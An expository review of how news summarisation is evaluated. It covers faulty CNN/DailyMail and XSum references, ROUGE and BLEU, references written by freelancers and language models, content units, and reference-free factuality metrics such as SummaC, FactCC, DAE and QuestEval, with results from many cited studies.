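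In *What is this Article about?*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019) print a complete example. The reference reports that a man and a child died after a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The remaining text opens with the location of "the incident" without first saying what happened, and it never uses the word "Portugal". A reader can work out the country because the text places the beach south-west of Lisbon, so this reference is reasonably faithful.

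Other gaps are harder to fill. In an example from *FEQA* (2020), the source text mentions only a "Ms Wood", while the reference gives her first name, Leanne, and describes her as the leader of Plaid Cymru, a Welsh political party. A summariser that didn't already know these details could not learn them from the text. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) notes more generally that even a model trained on XSum may be unable to recover everything in a reference from its article.

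### How many references are faulty?

The answer depends on what an auditor counts as a fault. Kryściński and colleagues searched for text left behind by automatic web scraping, such as links to other articles, placeholder text and page code. One CNN/DailyMail reference about the footballer Michael Carrick ends with the word "READ" and a link to a story about a Christmas party. ROUGE counts the words of that link as part of the correct summary.

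They found such debris in 0.47% of the training pairs, 5.92% of the validation pairs and 4.19% of the test pairs. Debris is therefore about ten times as common in the data researchers use for scoring as in the data they use for training. A change in the web pages may explain this, since the validation and test articles come from March and April 2015, and about nine in ten of them are from the Daily Mail. These percentages are a minimum, because simple text patterns can't detect a reference that omits the main point or adds a fact.

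People have to read the articles to find facts that appear only in the references. *How well do you know your summarization datasets?* (2021) reports a manual check of samples from three datasets. In 18% of the CNN/DailyMail samples, the reference contained a name or a claim that the article didn't support. The paper also describes XSum as very noisy.

Three trained annotators read each article with its reference and marked every passage in the reference that the article didn't support, noting whether it misrepresented the article or added something new. They did not mark paraphrases or anything they could infer from the article. A reference counted as unfaithful only if all three marked at least one word in common.

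Even under that rule, 76.9% of the references were unfaithful. Additions were the main cause, appearing in 73.1% of the references, while 7.4% misrepresented something in the article. The same annotators judged summaries from four models trained on XSum and found that between 73.1% and 79.3% of each model's summaries were unfaithful. By this measure, the references were unfaithful about as often as the model summaries that researchers used them to grade.

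Some of these faults are slight. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting the two. If a journalist writes "President Obama" in the summary, that counts as misrepresenting the text, though no reader would be misled. The 76.9% figure measures how often a reference goes beyond its article, not how serious the fault is.

Zhang and colleagues asked instead how good the references are as summaries. Their crowd workers rated the references and the models' summaries for the same 200 articles, on the same scales. The table shows how many model settings got a higher rating than the reference. XSum has only 17 settings because one small model kept returning empty summaries.

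| Quality | CNN/DailyMail reference | Settings rated higher | XSum reference | Settings rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (0–1) | 0.84 | 14 of 18 | 0.37 | 16 of 17 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 3.20 | 15 of 18 | 4.13 | 12 of 17 |
| Relevance (1–5) | 3.94 | 14 of 18 | 3.00 | 16 of 17 |

The ratings fit how each dataset was made. CNN/DailyMail's references are mostly faithful, but they read badly because they are bullet points run together. An XSum reference is one complete sentence by a professional writer, so it reads well, but much of it has no support in the rest of the article. On CNN/DailyMail, the only models that scored below the references on coherence were the three versions of GPT-3 without instruction tuning, when prompted without examples.

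XSum's low relevance score is harder to explain, because the BBC's opening sentence is supposed to convey what the story is about. Annotators saw only the rest of the article, so perhaps they considered facts that weren't in it irrelevant. They may also have scored relevance lower because they had just judged the summary unfaithful.

By these ratings, 16% of the CNN/DailyMail references and 63% of the XSum references are unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues also found that most XSum references were unfaithful, but their figure was higher, at 77%. Their trained annotators, who went through each sentence word by word, probably noticed more than crowd workers who gave a single yes or no, and the samples were different.

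### Three copied sentences against the reference

Stiennon and colleagues found a different sign that the references may be poor. Their labelers gave CNN/DailyMail's references an average of 5.54 out of 7 for overall quality, but gave lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, an average of 6.23. If these ratings are right, lead-3 summaries are better on average than the references. The team suspected a mistake and checked the result in two ways.

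They first looked at length. Lead-3 summaries averaged 475 characters and the references 314. Among the lead-3 summaries, each additional 100 characters went with a gain of 0.34 in quality. Taking 161 characters off the average gives

$$6.23 - 1.61 \times 0.34 \approx 5.68.$$

Length therefore accounts for about 0.55 of the original gap of 0.69, and the remaining 0.14 is too small to show that lead-3 is better. The calculation is also rough, because it assumes a straight-line relationship and applies it to summaries much shorter than most lead-3 summaries. But even a tie would mean, as the team observed, that a model that imitated the references perfectly could do no better than a program that copies three sentences.

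T5's summaries averaged 316 characters, almost exactly the length of the references, so the two can be compared without adjusting for length. Labelers gave T5's summaries 5.92. In T5's summaries, 69% of the pairs of adjacent words matched the article in order, against 37% in the references. This copying probably helped T5 avoid unsupported claims.

The team also read a sample of 143 of the labelers' judgements. In 20 cases, the labeler scored lead-3 at least three points above the reference, and in 7 cases the reference led by a similar margin. Of the 20 references that lost badly, 13 omitted a key point of the article and 10 added information that the article didn't contain, so at least three did both. The team found the labelers' explanations for these scores reasonable. Like the 13 references that omitted a key point, the robots reference left out both the firm and its event.

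Removing the 20 cases would raise the references' score relative to lead-3 by about half a point. That would eliminate most of the gap, although it biases the comparison toward the references by dropping their worst losses and keeping their seven big wins. So the typical CNN/DailyMail reference is probably not much worse than lead-3, and about one in seven accounts for most of the gap. This overlaps with the length explanation, since a longer summary has more room for a key point that the highlights omit because the headline covers it.

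Choppy writing is unlikely to be the cause. The references had started as bullet points, so the team had told labelers to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences flowed. The labelers' marks therefore probably understate how poorly the references read.

### Unfaithful is not the same as false

The journalists were writing for people who had the whole article, so these problems don't mean they did their jobs badly. Narayan and colleagues stress in their 2019 paper that the BBC's opening sentence is meant for readers to read together with the article. Readers of the Daily Mail's highlights likewise have the headline above them and the full story below. An opening sentence that repeated only what came later, or a highlight that repeated the headline, would serve those readers worse.

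A detail that is missing from the article may still be true, because a summary's faithfulness depends only on whether the article supports it. One article in the study by Maynez and colleagues reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The reference correctly dates the election to 2016, but the article doesn't give the year, so "2016" counts as an unsupported addition under the annotators' rules. The description of Leanne Wood is unfaithful but true as well. A summary can also be faithful but false if it accurately repeats a mistake in the article.

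The 76.9% figure therefore does not estimate how many XSum references are false. Maynez and colleagues used Wikipedia and Google to check whether unfaithful summaries were true, but only for the models' summaries. They left out the references because these were "presumably factual", which is a fair assumption about most BBC reporting, but they did not test it. However, *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) argues that highlights and introductions commonly exaggerate facts to attract clicks. Such exaggeration would make a reference false as well as unfaithful.

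Maynez and colleagues also ran an automatic classifier that labels whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. It labelled 20% of the references contradictory and 47% neutral. The neutral share was higher than for any of the four models, as would be expected if the references added true background information. Neither number is strong evidence, because the classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences and the team warned that it was not well suited to whole articles.

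The defence works less well for omissions, although people do disagree about what is important. Kryściński and colleagues had five people summarise each of 100 articles and highlight the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, yet on average less than one sentence per article was highlighted by at least three of the five people. A labeler who complains that a reference omits a key point may therefore have different priorities from the journalist. But differences in taste should sometimes favour the reference and sometimes lead-3, and the large gaps in the lead-3 check favoured lead-3 by 20 to 7. Lead-3's extra length may explain part of that imbalance, but the missing headlines explain the omissions more directly.

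Researchers also disagree about whether a summary should ever include information that is not in the article. Maynez and colleagues think it may, if the additions are true and improve the summary. For example, knowing which party Ms Wood leads would help a reader who has never heard of her.

Even on that view, the references are a poor basis for scoring. A summariser that uses only the article will usually miss the facts the reference adds and lose recall, however well it writes. A summariser that adds facts that aren't in the article will score higher when they match the reference, but models that learn to do this mostly get the facts wrong.

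The summaries of the Goldsmith article show that ROUGE can rank an accurate summary first and still give a false one a high score. The highest ROUGE-1 score, 66.7, went to an accurate sentence stating that Goldsmith would contest the election. Another model wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, which gets the party, the first name and the result wrong. That sentence scored 45.7, higher than the average score of any of the five models the team tested on the 500 articles.

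## Would better references close the gap?

Whether a better reference would help depends on why the metric and the readers disagree. The reference may be bad. It may be good, but only one of many good summaries of the article. Or the system's summary may be better than the reference, in which case every improvement makes it differ from the reference and lowers its score.

To separate these causes, suppose a local newspaper reports that the council will close Mill Bridge from March until September for repairs. Walkers will have a temporary footbridge, buses will take the ring road, and shopkeepers are worried. The bad reference consists of two highlights written for readers who have already seen the headline: "Shopkeepers fear losing trade. Buses will use the ring road." The good reference is "The council will close Mill Bridge for repairs from March until September."

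| Invented summary | ROUGE-1 F1, bad reference | ROUGE-1 F1, good reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Bridge will close for repairs from March until September. | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Drivers can't use Mill Bridge during six months of repair work starting in March. | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Mill Bridge will close for repairs from March until September, but walkers can use a temporary footbridge. | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The new reference corrects only the first summary's score. The second summary gives nearly the same information but shares only the words "Mill", "Bridge" and "March" with the new reference. The third adds a fact that pedestrians would want, which makes its score 0.22 lower than the first summary's.

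### New references from freelance writers

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of better references in their 2024 benchmark. They hired six freelance writers through Upwork, choosing the best from a trial round, and took 50 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Three writers summarised each article in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Each summary took 12 to 15 minutes and earned the writer $4.

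Crowd workers rated a sample of the results well above the original references. Across the two datasets, average scores rose from 0.64 to 0.93 for faithfulness, from 3.59 to 4.39 for coherence and from 3.45 to 4.26 for relevance.

The team then recalculated ROUGE-L on XSum with the freelancers' summaries as references. Its correlation with faithfulness across systems went from negative to clearly positive. One would expect this change if BRIO and Pegasus had been earning points for unsupported details under the old references.

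Zhang and colleagues call this an initial study, and it covers one metric, one aspect of summary quality and one dataset. The new references also differed from the old ones in more than quality, because their writers saw the whole BBC article, including the opening sentence that XSum removes, and wrote about twice as much as a typical one-sentence reference. The result is good evidence that XSum's references caused the reversal, but it doesn't show how well ROUGE would do on relevance or on CNN/DailyMail.

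Researchers in machine translation had already found that changing the references can change how systems rank. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, studied 22 English-to-German systems. Human translations tend to keep traces of the source language, such as its word order, and BLEU gives higher scores to systems that do the same. The team therefore asked linguists to paraphrase the standard references as much as possible without changing the meaning.

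Kendall's tau between BLEU and human ratings rose from 0.72 to 0.79, even though raters judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the originals, at 81.8 out of 100 against 85.3. Freitag and colleagues suspect that paraphrases are simply harder to rate. Even so, the reference that people rate highest isn't necessarily the one that makes a metric most reliable. The team also compared a basic system with two that used extra German text to produce more natural translations:

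| | Basic system | With automatic post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0–100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

Scoring against the standard reference ranks the worst system first, while scoring against the paraphrase ranks all three systems correctly, though by tiny margins. Much of the overlap with standard references came from stock phrases such as the German for "he said". Matches with the paraphrases more often involved names and facts.

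Paraphrasing references can help less with summarisation, because a summary can differ from its reference in content as well as style. A paraphrase of the robots reference would still leave out the firm and its event.

### References written by language models

Writing one new reference for every article in CNN/DailyMail's test set would take nearly 2,900 hours at 15 minutes each. A language model can write hundreds in a few hours. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two models, Llama2-70B (2023) and Qwen1.5-72B (2024), write two-sentence references. They checked these against the human ratings from SummEval and from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The table gives system-level Kendall's tau with the original references and with each model's.

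| Human ratings | ROUGE-L, original | ROUGE-L, Qwen | ROUGE-L, Llama | BERTScore, original | BERTScore, Qwen | BERTScore, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, relevance | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| CNN/DailyMail, relevance | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SummEval, relevance | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| XSum, coherence | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
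| CNN/DailyMail, coherence | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| SummEval, coherence | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Agreement with human ratings of relevance improves everywhere, and most on XSum, where the original references were worst. With Qwen's references, ROUGE-L correctly orders 116 of XSum's 136 pairs of systems for relevance, up from 86. The gain on CNN/DailyMail is smaller, as expected if its original references were less bad than XSum's.

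Coherence on XSum is the exception. Annotators gave the highest coherence marks there mostly to systems that had seen XSum references, either in training or as examples in the prompt. Those systems wrote in the style of the original references, which raised their metric scores. The new references probably give them less of an advantage, so the metrics agree less with annotators on coherence.

In a rough test, references written by a language model did not appear to favor summaries from related models. Xu and colleagues report BERTScores for 21 models on four news datasets, using one set of references from Qwen and another from Llama. Switching from Qwen's references to Llama's raised the average score by 0.61 points. If references rewarded resemblance to the model that wrote them, the Qwen models should have gained less than the Llama models. Instead, the four Qwen2 models gained 0.89 points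 and the four Llama 3.2 models gained 0.50.

When scores were close, the top rank still depended on which model wrote the references. On XSum and CNN/DailyMail, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with Qwen's references, and a Llama 3.2 model came first with Llama's. Xu and colleagues averaged the two scores to limit such effects. They also warn that a small model could score higher than it should by making the same mistake about an article as the model that wrote the reference.

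Comparing model families can't detect a bias that favours language models in general. In the 2024 benchmark, such a bias could raise the correlations, because annotators also preferred many of the language models to BRIO and Pegasus. The SummEval results are more informative because its systems predate instruction-tuned models. BERTScore's correlation with relevance nearly doubled on those systems, so better references must explain at least part of the improvement. ROUGE-L gained little on the same systems, which suggests that a metric needs both a good reference and some tolerance for rewording.

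Translation provides stronger, though indirect, evidence of self-favouring. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write test passages in four languages with little training data, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the passages into English, and the model that wrote each passage judged the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first.

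Part of this bias came from the judging. When an independent metric scored the translations instead, each model's advantage on its own passages shrank but did not disappear. The scoring used no references, and the team expects such habits to matter much less in languages with plenty of training data, so the risk is probably smaller for English news. It is still a good reason not to let a model write the references for a comparison that includes it.

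### One good summary among many

The freelancers and the best language model, instruction-tuned GPT-3, wrote in very different styles. Zhang and colleagues found that the passages GPT-3 copied from the articles averaged 12.1 words, while those the freelancers copied averaged 2.07. In ten pairs of summaries that the team analysed by hand, GPT-3 sometimes copied whole sentences and the freelancers never did. Yet annotators who compared the freelancers' summaries with GPT-3's liked them about equally. A freelancer's summary is therefore a good reference, but it would still give GPT-3 a low score for word overlap.

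For the handbag article, using the freelancer's summary as the reference nearly closes the gap in ROUGE-1 scores, but the faulty summary still ranks first. The score of the faulty summary, from GPT-3 without instruction tuning, falls from 0.42 to 0.39, while that of the accurate one, from the instruction-tuned model, rises from 0.17 to 0.36. The faulty summary shares phrases such as "extremely good investment" with the freelancer's, while the accurate one has "embellished" where the freelancer wrote "studded".

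Adding references is the standard remedy. ROUGE scores the summary against each reference and takes the highest score or the average. In the bridge example, a second reference could read "From March drivers can't cross Mill Bridge because of six months of repair work." The second summary's best score would rise from 0.23 to 0.71. The third summary, which mentions the footbridge, would stay at 0.69, still behind the first.

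*References Matter* measured how much the choice of reference affects system rankings. It used the SummEval articles, each with 11 human references, and added summaries from four newer language models to those from the older systems. It picked one reference per article at random, ranked the systems, and repeated this 100 times. For ROUGE-1, the average tau between two of these rankings was 0.51, which means that two equally valid sets of references put roughly a quarter of the pairs of systems in opposite orders. The average was 0.79 for BERTScore and 0.86 for BLEURT. When each summary received its highest ROUGE score across several references, ROUGE needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore was with one.

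Human summaries vary so much that they score badly against one another. When the team scored each of the 11 human summaries against the other ten, ROUGE-L averaged only 28.5 points. The team also scored the original CNN/DailyMail highlights against the ten crowd-written references, and the highlights did worse than nearly every system on metrics that count shared word sequences. This supports the complaint that the highlights are unusual even among human summaries.

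More references help only if they cover good outputs that the existing ones miss. Freitag and colleagues found that BLEU reached a tau of 0.76 with the better of two standard translations as its reference, and 0.75 with both. Adding the second probably didn't help because both had the same translated style. Language models could easily supply more variety. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite each reference in ten ways, for example by changing the sentence structure or the level of formality. The extra versions brought metrics closer to human ratings on translation, summarisation and image captioning. But all ten versions contain the same facts as the original reference, so they can't help a summary that covers different ones.

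Independent summaries written by several language models might not add much variety either. *References Matter* found that summaries by four models resembled one another more than summaries by different people did. Liu and colleagues found similar uniformity in a 2026 study of five newer models, which all used a narrower vocabulary than human writers and followed the source's order more closely.

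Extra human references also seem to help less with newer systems. Each added reference brought the metrics closer to human ratings of individual summaries by the older SummEval systems. *References Matter* also tested four language models on other genres and found that extra references made no difference or slightly lowered the correlation with human ratings. That result is tentative because the test covered so few documents and models, but we would expect it if most differences in wording no longer reflected differences in quality.

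### Matching facts instead of words

Another approach is to remove wording from the comparison. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, broke reference summaries into atomic content units, each a single fact with just enough context to make sense. The researchers wrote the units themselves, and crowd workers then decided whether each unit was present in a system's summary, in any wording. The score is the share of units present:

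$$f = \frac{\text{units found in the summary}}{\text{units in the reference}}.$$

Like recall, this score tends to favour long summaries, so a second version lowers the score of any summary longer than the reference.

The good bridge reference yields five units: the bridge will close, the council is closing it, the reason is repairs, the closure starts in March, and it ends in September. All three invented summaries omit the council and contain the other four units, if the crowd worker counts six months from March as ending in September. Each therefore scores 0.80, and the second summary no longer loses points for its wording. Mentioning the footbridge still adds nothing to the third summary's score, and the version that adjusts for length would lower that score. A developer who used that version as a reward would be training the model to leave the footbridge out.

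Asking about one fact at a time makes people more consistent. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.76, against 0.49 for SummEval's crowd workers. The method also shows how much of GPT-3's low ROUGE score comes from wording. On 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, crowd workers also rated how well each summary covered the article, without using a reference:

| System | Rating without a reference (1–5) | Share of the reference's units |
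|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 3.76 | 0.27 |
| BART | 3.52 | 0.37 |
| BRIO | 3.49 | 0.43 |
| T0 | 3.24 | 0.30 |

GPT-3's summaries had the highest rating but the lowest share of the reference's units. They were about as long as BART's and BRIO's, and annotators accepted any wording, so the low share must be because they contained different facts from those in the reference. The recall version of ROUGE-L ranked twelve fine-tuned CNN/DailyMail summarisers much as the unit scores did, with a tau of 0.88. For those systems, ROUGE was already a fair substitute for matching facts by hand, and better matching alone would not have changed the ranking much.

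This evidence doesn't show whether GPT-3's facts were better than the reference's or merely different. The same workers rated the references only 2.94, which suggests that their facts were poorly chosen. Liu and colleagues are more cautious, because workers who had not seen the article also liked GPT-3's summaries best. A fairer test would take units from the freelancers' summaries, which were good references.

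Content units also have problems. The 2022 team used one reference per article and weighted every unit equally. The older Pyramid method, which they built on, takes units from several references and can give more weight to facts that more writers include. This makes scores depend less on one person's choices, but a summary still gets no credit for a useful fact that every writer left out.

Deciding what counts as one fact also depends partly on judgement. *QAPyramid* (2024) criticises the units for varying in content and size between annotators, and Liu and colleagues concede that a practical definition may be impossible. Language models can write the units instead. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024), annotators judged model-written units to be about as good as human ones, although the human units worked better for scoring individual summaries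 of shorter texts.

### When the summary is better than the reference

Metrics that score a summary by how closely it matches a reference can't give it a higher score for improving on that reference. Only a better reference would fix this, and even professionally written ones may not be good enough. Raters scored instruction-tuned GPT-3 above the freelance writers for faithfulness (0.98 to 0.93) and relevance (4.40 to 4.26), but below them for coherence. Zhang and colleagues concluded that treating reference summaries as the correct answer may be too restrictive once models write this well.

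More effort can put human references ahead of model summaries again, at least on harder material. Liu and colleagues (2026) had 81 people write 120 new summaries of items from their five datasets. The writers had up to two hours for each summary and could consult outside sources but not use AI tools. On the five-point scale, their summaries beat the five models' average by 0.39 to 0.51 for informativeness and 0.32 to 0.45 for faithfulness. The datasets' own references had smaller leads on the same items. The models still scored slightly higher on coherence, so even the new references would be the wrong standard for judging how well a summary reads.

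## Do metrics that need no reference do better?

A metric that compares the summary with the article avoids the problem of bad references. It is also cheaper, because human-written references are expensive to collect (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025, *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*). The approach looked promising on the older systems in SummEval. In *QuestEval*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) reported a correlation of 0.42 between their metric and experts' marks for the consistency of individual summaries. The correlation for ROUGE-1 was 0.18, even with 11 references per article. For relevance, the two metrics were nearly equal, at 0.39 for QuestEval and 0.36 for ROUGE-1.

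Most reference-free metrics measure faithfulness, though researchers call them factuality metrics.

### Does the article support the sentence?

*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the two main methods with a short article: "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." The summary, "The Knicks beat the Bucks", names the wrong team.

One method uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The model compares the summary with each sentence of the article:

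| Article sentence | Contradicts | Neutral | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Knicks beat the Rockets. | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| The fans were excited. | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, turn such a table into a score. Let $E_{ij}$ be the probability that article sentence $i$ supports summary sentence $j$. The simplest version of their metric takes the best support for each of the $N$ summary sentences and averages the results:

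$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij}.$$

The Knicks summary has one sentence, so it scores 0.08. The formula does not count the contradiction, so the score is low only because neither article sentence supports the claim.

Splitting the texts into sentences can greatly change an entailment model's score. In one example from Laban and colleagues, a model given a whole article and a three-sentence summary put the probability of support at 0.91, although the article did not support the last sentence. When the model compared the texts sentence by sentence, the highest support that any article sentence gave the last summary sentence was 0.04, which lowered the summary's score to 0.67.

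FactCC compares each summary sentence with the whole article. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained it on about a million examples generated from sentences in CNN/DailyMail articles. They labelled the original sentences and machine-made paraphrases as correct, and made incorrect examples by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by adding or removing "not". The error in the Knicks summary is much like a swapped name, so FactCC should give that summary a low score.

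*Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) introduced dependency arc entailment (DAE), which checks the grammatical links between words. In the Knicks summary, "beat" is linked to its subject, "Knicks", and to its object, "Bucks". DAE should accept the first link and reject the second. A single rejected link is enough to label the summary unfaithful, and it also shows where the error is.

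### Does the article give the same answer?

The other method asks questions. QAFactEval works in four steps:

1. It picks a phrase from the summary, such as "the Bucks".
2. A language model writes a question that this phrase answers: "Who did the Knicks beat?"
3. A question-answering model answers the question from the article: "the Rockets".
4. The metric compares the two answers. In this example the similarity score is 0.20.

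The metric repeats this for other phrases and averages the scores. The phrase "the Knicks" would produce a question like "Who beat the Bucks?", which can't be answered from the article. QAFactEval scores unanswerable questions 0. But if the model missed the false premise and answered "the Knicks", the answers would match perfectly, and the average for this false sentence would rise to 0.60.

QuestEval follows similar steps but compares answers by the words they share. It also generates questions from the article and checks whether the summary can answer them, to measure coverage.

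Two other metrics are meant to measure overall quality. *SUPERT* (Gao, Zhao and Eger, 2020) uses sentences from the article as a stand-in reference. BLANC, from *Fill in the BLANC* (Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon, 2020), measures how much a summary helps a language model with the article's text.

### Seven metrics on GPT-3's summaries

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), whose readers preferred GPT-3's summaries to BRIO's, also tested these seven metrics. They used 500 articles each from CNN, the Daily Mail, XSum and Newsroom, another news dataset. The table shows how readers and metrics ranked GPT-3, BRIO and T0. T0 was trained to follow prompts for many tasks, including summarisation on CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

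| Ranking by | CNN, best first | XSum, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | GPT-3, BRIO, T0 | GPT-3, T0, BRIO |
| SUPERT | BRIO, GPT-3, T0 | GPT-3, T0, BRIO |
| BLANC | BRIO, GPT-3, T0 | GPT-3, T0, BRIO |
| QuestEval | T0, BRIO, GPT-3 | BRIO, GPT-3, T0 |
| QAFactEval | BRIO, T0, GPT-3 | GPT-3, T0, BRIO |
| FactCC | GPT-3, T0, BRIO | GPT-3, T0, BRIO |
| DAE | BRIO, T0, GPT-3 | GPT-3, T0, BRIO |
| SummaC | BRIO, T0, GPT-3 | GPT-3, T0, BRIO |

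Six of the seven metrics reproduced the readers' ranking on XSum, but none did on CNN. The team expected readers to have similar preferences on Daily Mail articles, but no metric's ranking there matched the CNN readers' ranking either. As in the ROUGE comparison, the readers and the metrics judged summaries of different articles.

The agreement on XSum comes mostly from low scores for the other two systems. GPT-3's DAE score was 0.67 on CNN and 0.64 on XSum, while BRIO's fell from 0.76 to 0.30. Much of that drop was probably warranted, since BRIO had learned from XSum's references to add unsupported details. On CNN, however, four of the five factuality metrics ranked GPT-3 last, even though Goyal and colleagues rarely found a factual error in its summaries.

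The five factuality metrics shouldn't be judged by overall preference alone, because a dull summary with no errors should get full marks for faithfulness even though readers might prefer a livelier one. But this doesn't explain their CNN results, because crowd workers who rated faithfulness directly in the 2024 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues also scored GPT-3 slightly above BRIO on CNN/DailyMail. Of the five metrics, only FactCC scored GPT-3 above BRIO on CNN, and it scored BRIO higher on the Daily Mail.

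The objection doesn't apply to SUPERT and BLANC, which are supposed to measure overall quality. Their rankings came closest to the readers' on CNN, where the only difference was that both metrics scored BRIO above GPT-3. SUPERT's gap was 0.003.

### Old references and old errors

Goyal and colleagues suggest that references influence some of these metrics indirectly. They write that FactCC and DAE were trained on reference summaries as examples of correct text, and so reward the properties of those summaries. According to the original FactCC paper, however, that metric's correct examples were article sentences and their paraphrases.

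*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* describes synthetic training data for DAE that treats references as faithful, a poor assumption for XSum. But it also describes training DAE on errors that people had marked in XSum summaries. Goyal and colleagues used an updated DAE from that project, so their version may not have learned from references in this way.

The full version of QuestEval learns which questions are important from whether CNN/DailyMail references answer them. This affects only the coverage part of the score, which Goyal and colleagues left out. BARTScore, which they did not test, depends on references more clearly. It scores a summary against the article using a model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, so it measures how likely a model trained to imitate the references would be to write that summary. Metrics that need no reference can therefore still depend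 on references indirectly, but this probably doesn't explain most of GPT-3's low scores.

A better-supported explanation is that researchers designed and tuned the metrics on older systems' mistakes. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine sets of human judgements and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a metric's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries, for which chance is 50%. On CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval reached 80.3% for the oldest systems but only 61.6% for BART, Pegasus and T5. The metrics fell by about 10 points on average.

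Older systems often made obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves. Newer ones make errors that are harder to imitate by swapping names. In an example from *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, a summary places two boys in critical condition in the US Virgin Islands, although they were in hospital after a trip there. Every name is right, but the summary combines two facts wrongly.

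The pattern is less clear on XSum, where QAFactEval did better on the newer systems, with 65.9% against 60.5%. The study also didn't include summaries by large language models, so it can't show directly how much this problem contributed to GPT-3's scores.

### Scores that track copying

Comparing sentences in pairs also favours summaries that copy. Suppose an article reads "The Knicks played the Rockets on Tuesday. They won by ten points." The summary "The Knicks beat the Rockets" is faithful, but neither sentence alone supports it. SummaC could give it a low score, while a copy of either sentence would score close to 1.

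*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) measured this preference for copied text using SummEval's summaries. DAE's scores correlated at 0.38 with human ratings of faithfulness but at 0.76 with extractive density, which measures the length of copied passages. For FactCC, the figures were 0.36 and 0.59.

The team then tested how often each metric picked the more faithful of two systems. It repeated the test on pairs where both systems rephrased a good deal and had faithfulness ratings above 4.5 out of 5.

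| Metric | All pairs of systems | Pairs that rephrase and are faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive density | 81% | 40% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| New metric, trained not to rely on copying | 85% | 59% |

Copying is evidence of faithfulness, so density, which measures copying, did as well as DAE across all the systems. But density doesn't help among good systems that copy about equally little, and DAE and FactCC also did worse than chance there. These good systems come from a pool of only 16, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

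The new metric in the last row was trained to detect errors while being penalised for encoding how much the summary had copied. This made it better at comparing the stronger systems, so reliance on copying must have caused some of the earlier mistakes. At 59%, though, it would still often mislead a developer choosing between two good models.

Copying may also help explain the results for GPT-3. On the 2022 CNN articles, 41% of the adjacent word pairs in its summaries were new, against 36% for BRIO. On the BBC articles, GPT-3 copied more, with 42% new pairs against BRIO's 61%. This reversal matches the one in most of the metrics' rankings of the two models.

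### Every such metric implies a summariser

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a more general objection. A summarisation model scores possible summaries of an article and searches for one with a high score. A reference-free metric $M$ also gives a score to a summary $y$ of an article $a$, so it implies a summariser of its own, which would always write

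$$y^* = \arg\max_y M(a,y).$$

No system can score higher on a metric than one that always outputs the highest-scoring summary, whatever the real quality of its summaries. Deutsch and colleagues approximated such a system for QuestEval with a program that built summaries one sentence at a time, always adding the article sentence that raised the score most. On two collections of CNN/DailyMail summaries, these extracts got higher QuestEval scores than every real system. On one of the collections, they were among the worst by ROUGE-2.

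The team then scored the real systems using the extracts as references, and these scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with QuestEval's. QuestEval therefore behaves much like a reference-based metric whose references are the summaries it scores highest, and a system that writes a better summary can lose points because it differs from them.

The experiment is weaker as evidence that the extracts were bad, because the team relied on ROUGE instead of human ratings. The team also found that nearly all systems scored higher on QuestEval than the human references did, and interpreted this as a bias against human writing. But CNN/DailyMail's references are so poor that many of those systems may have deserved their higher scores.

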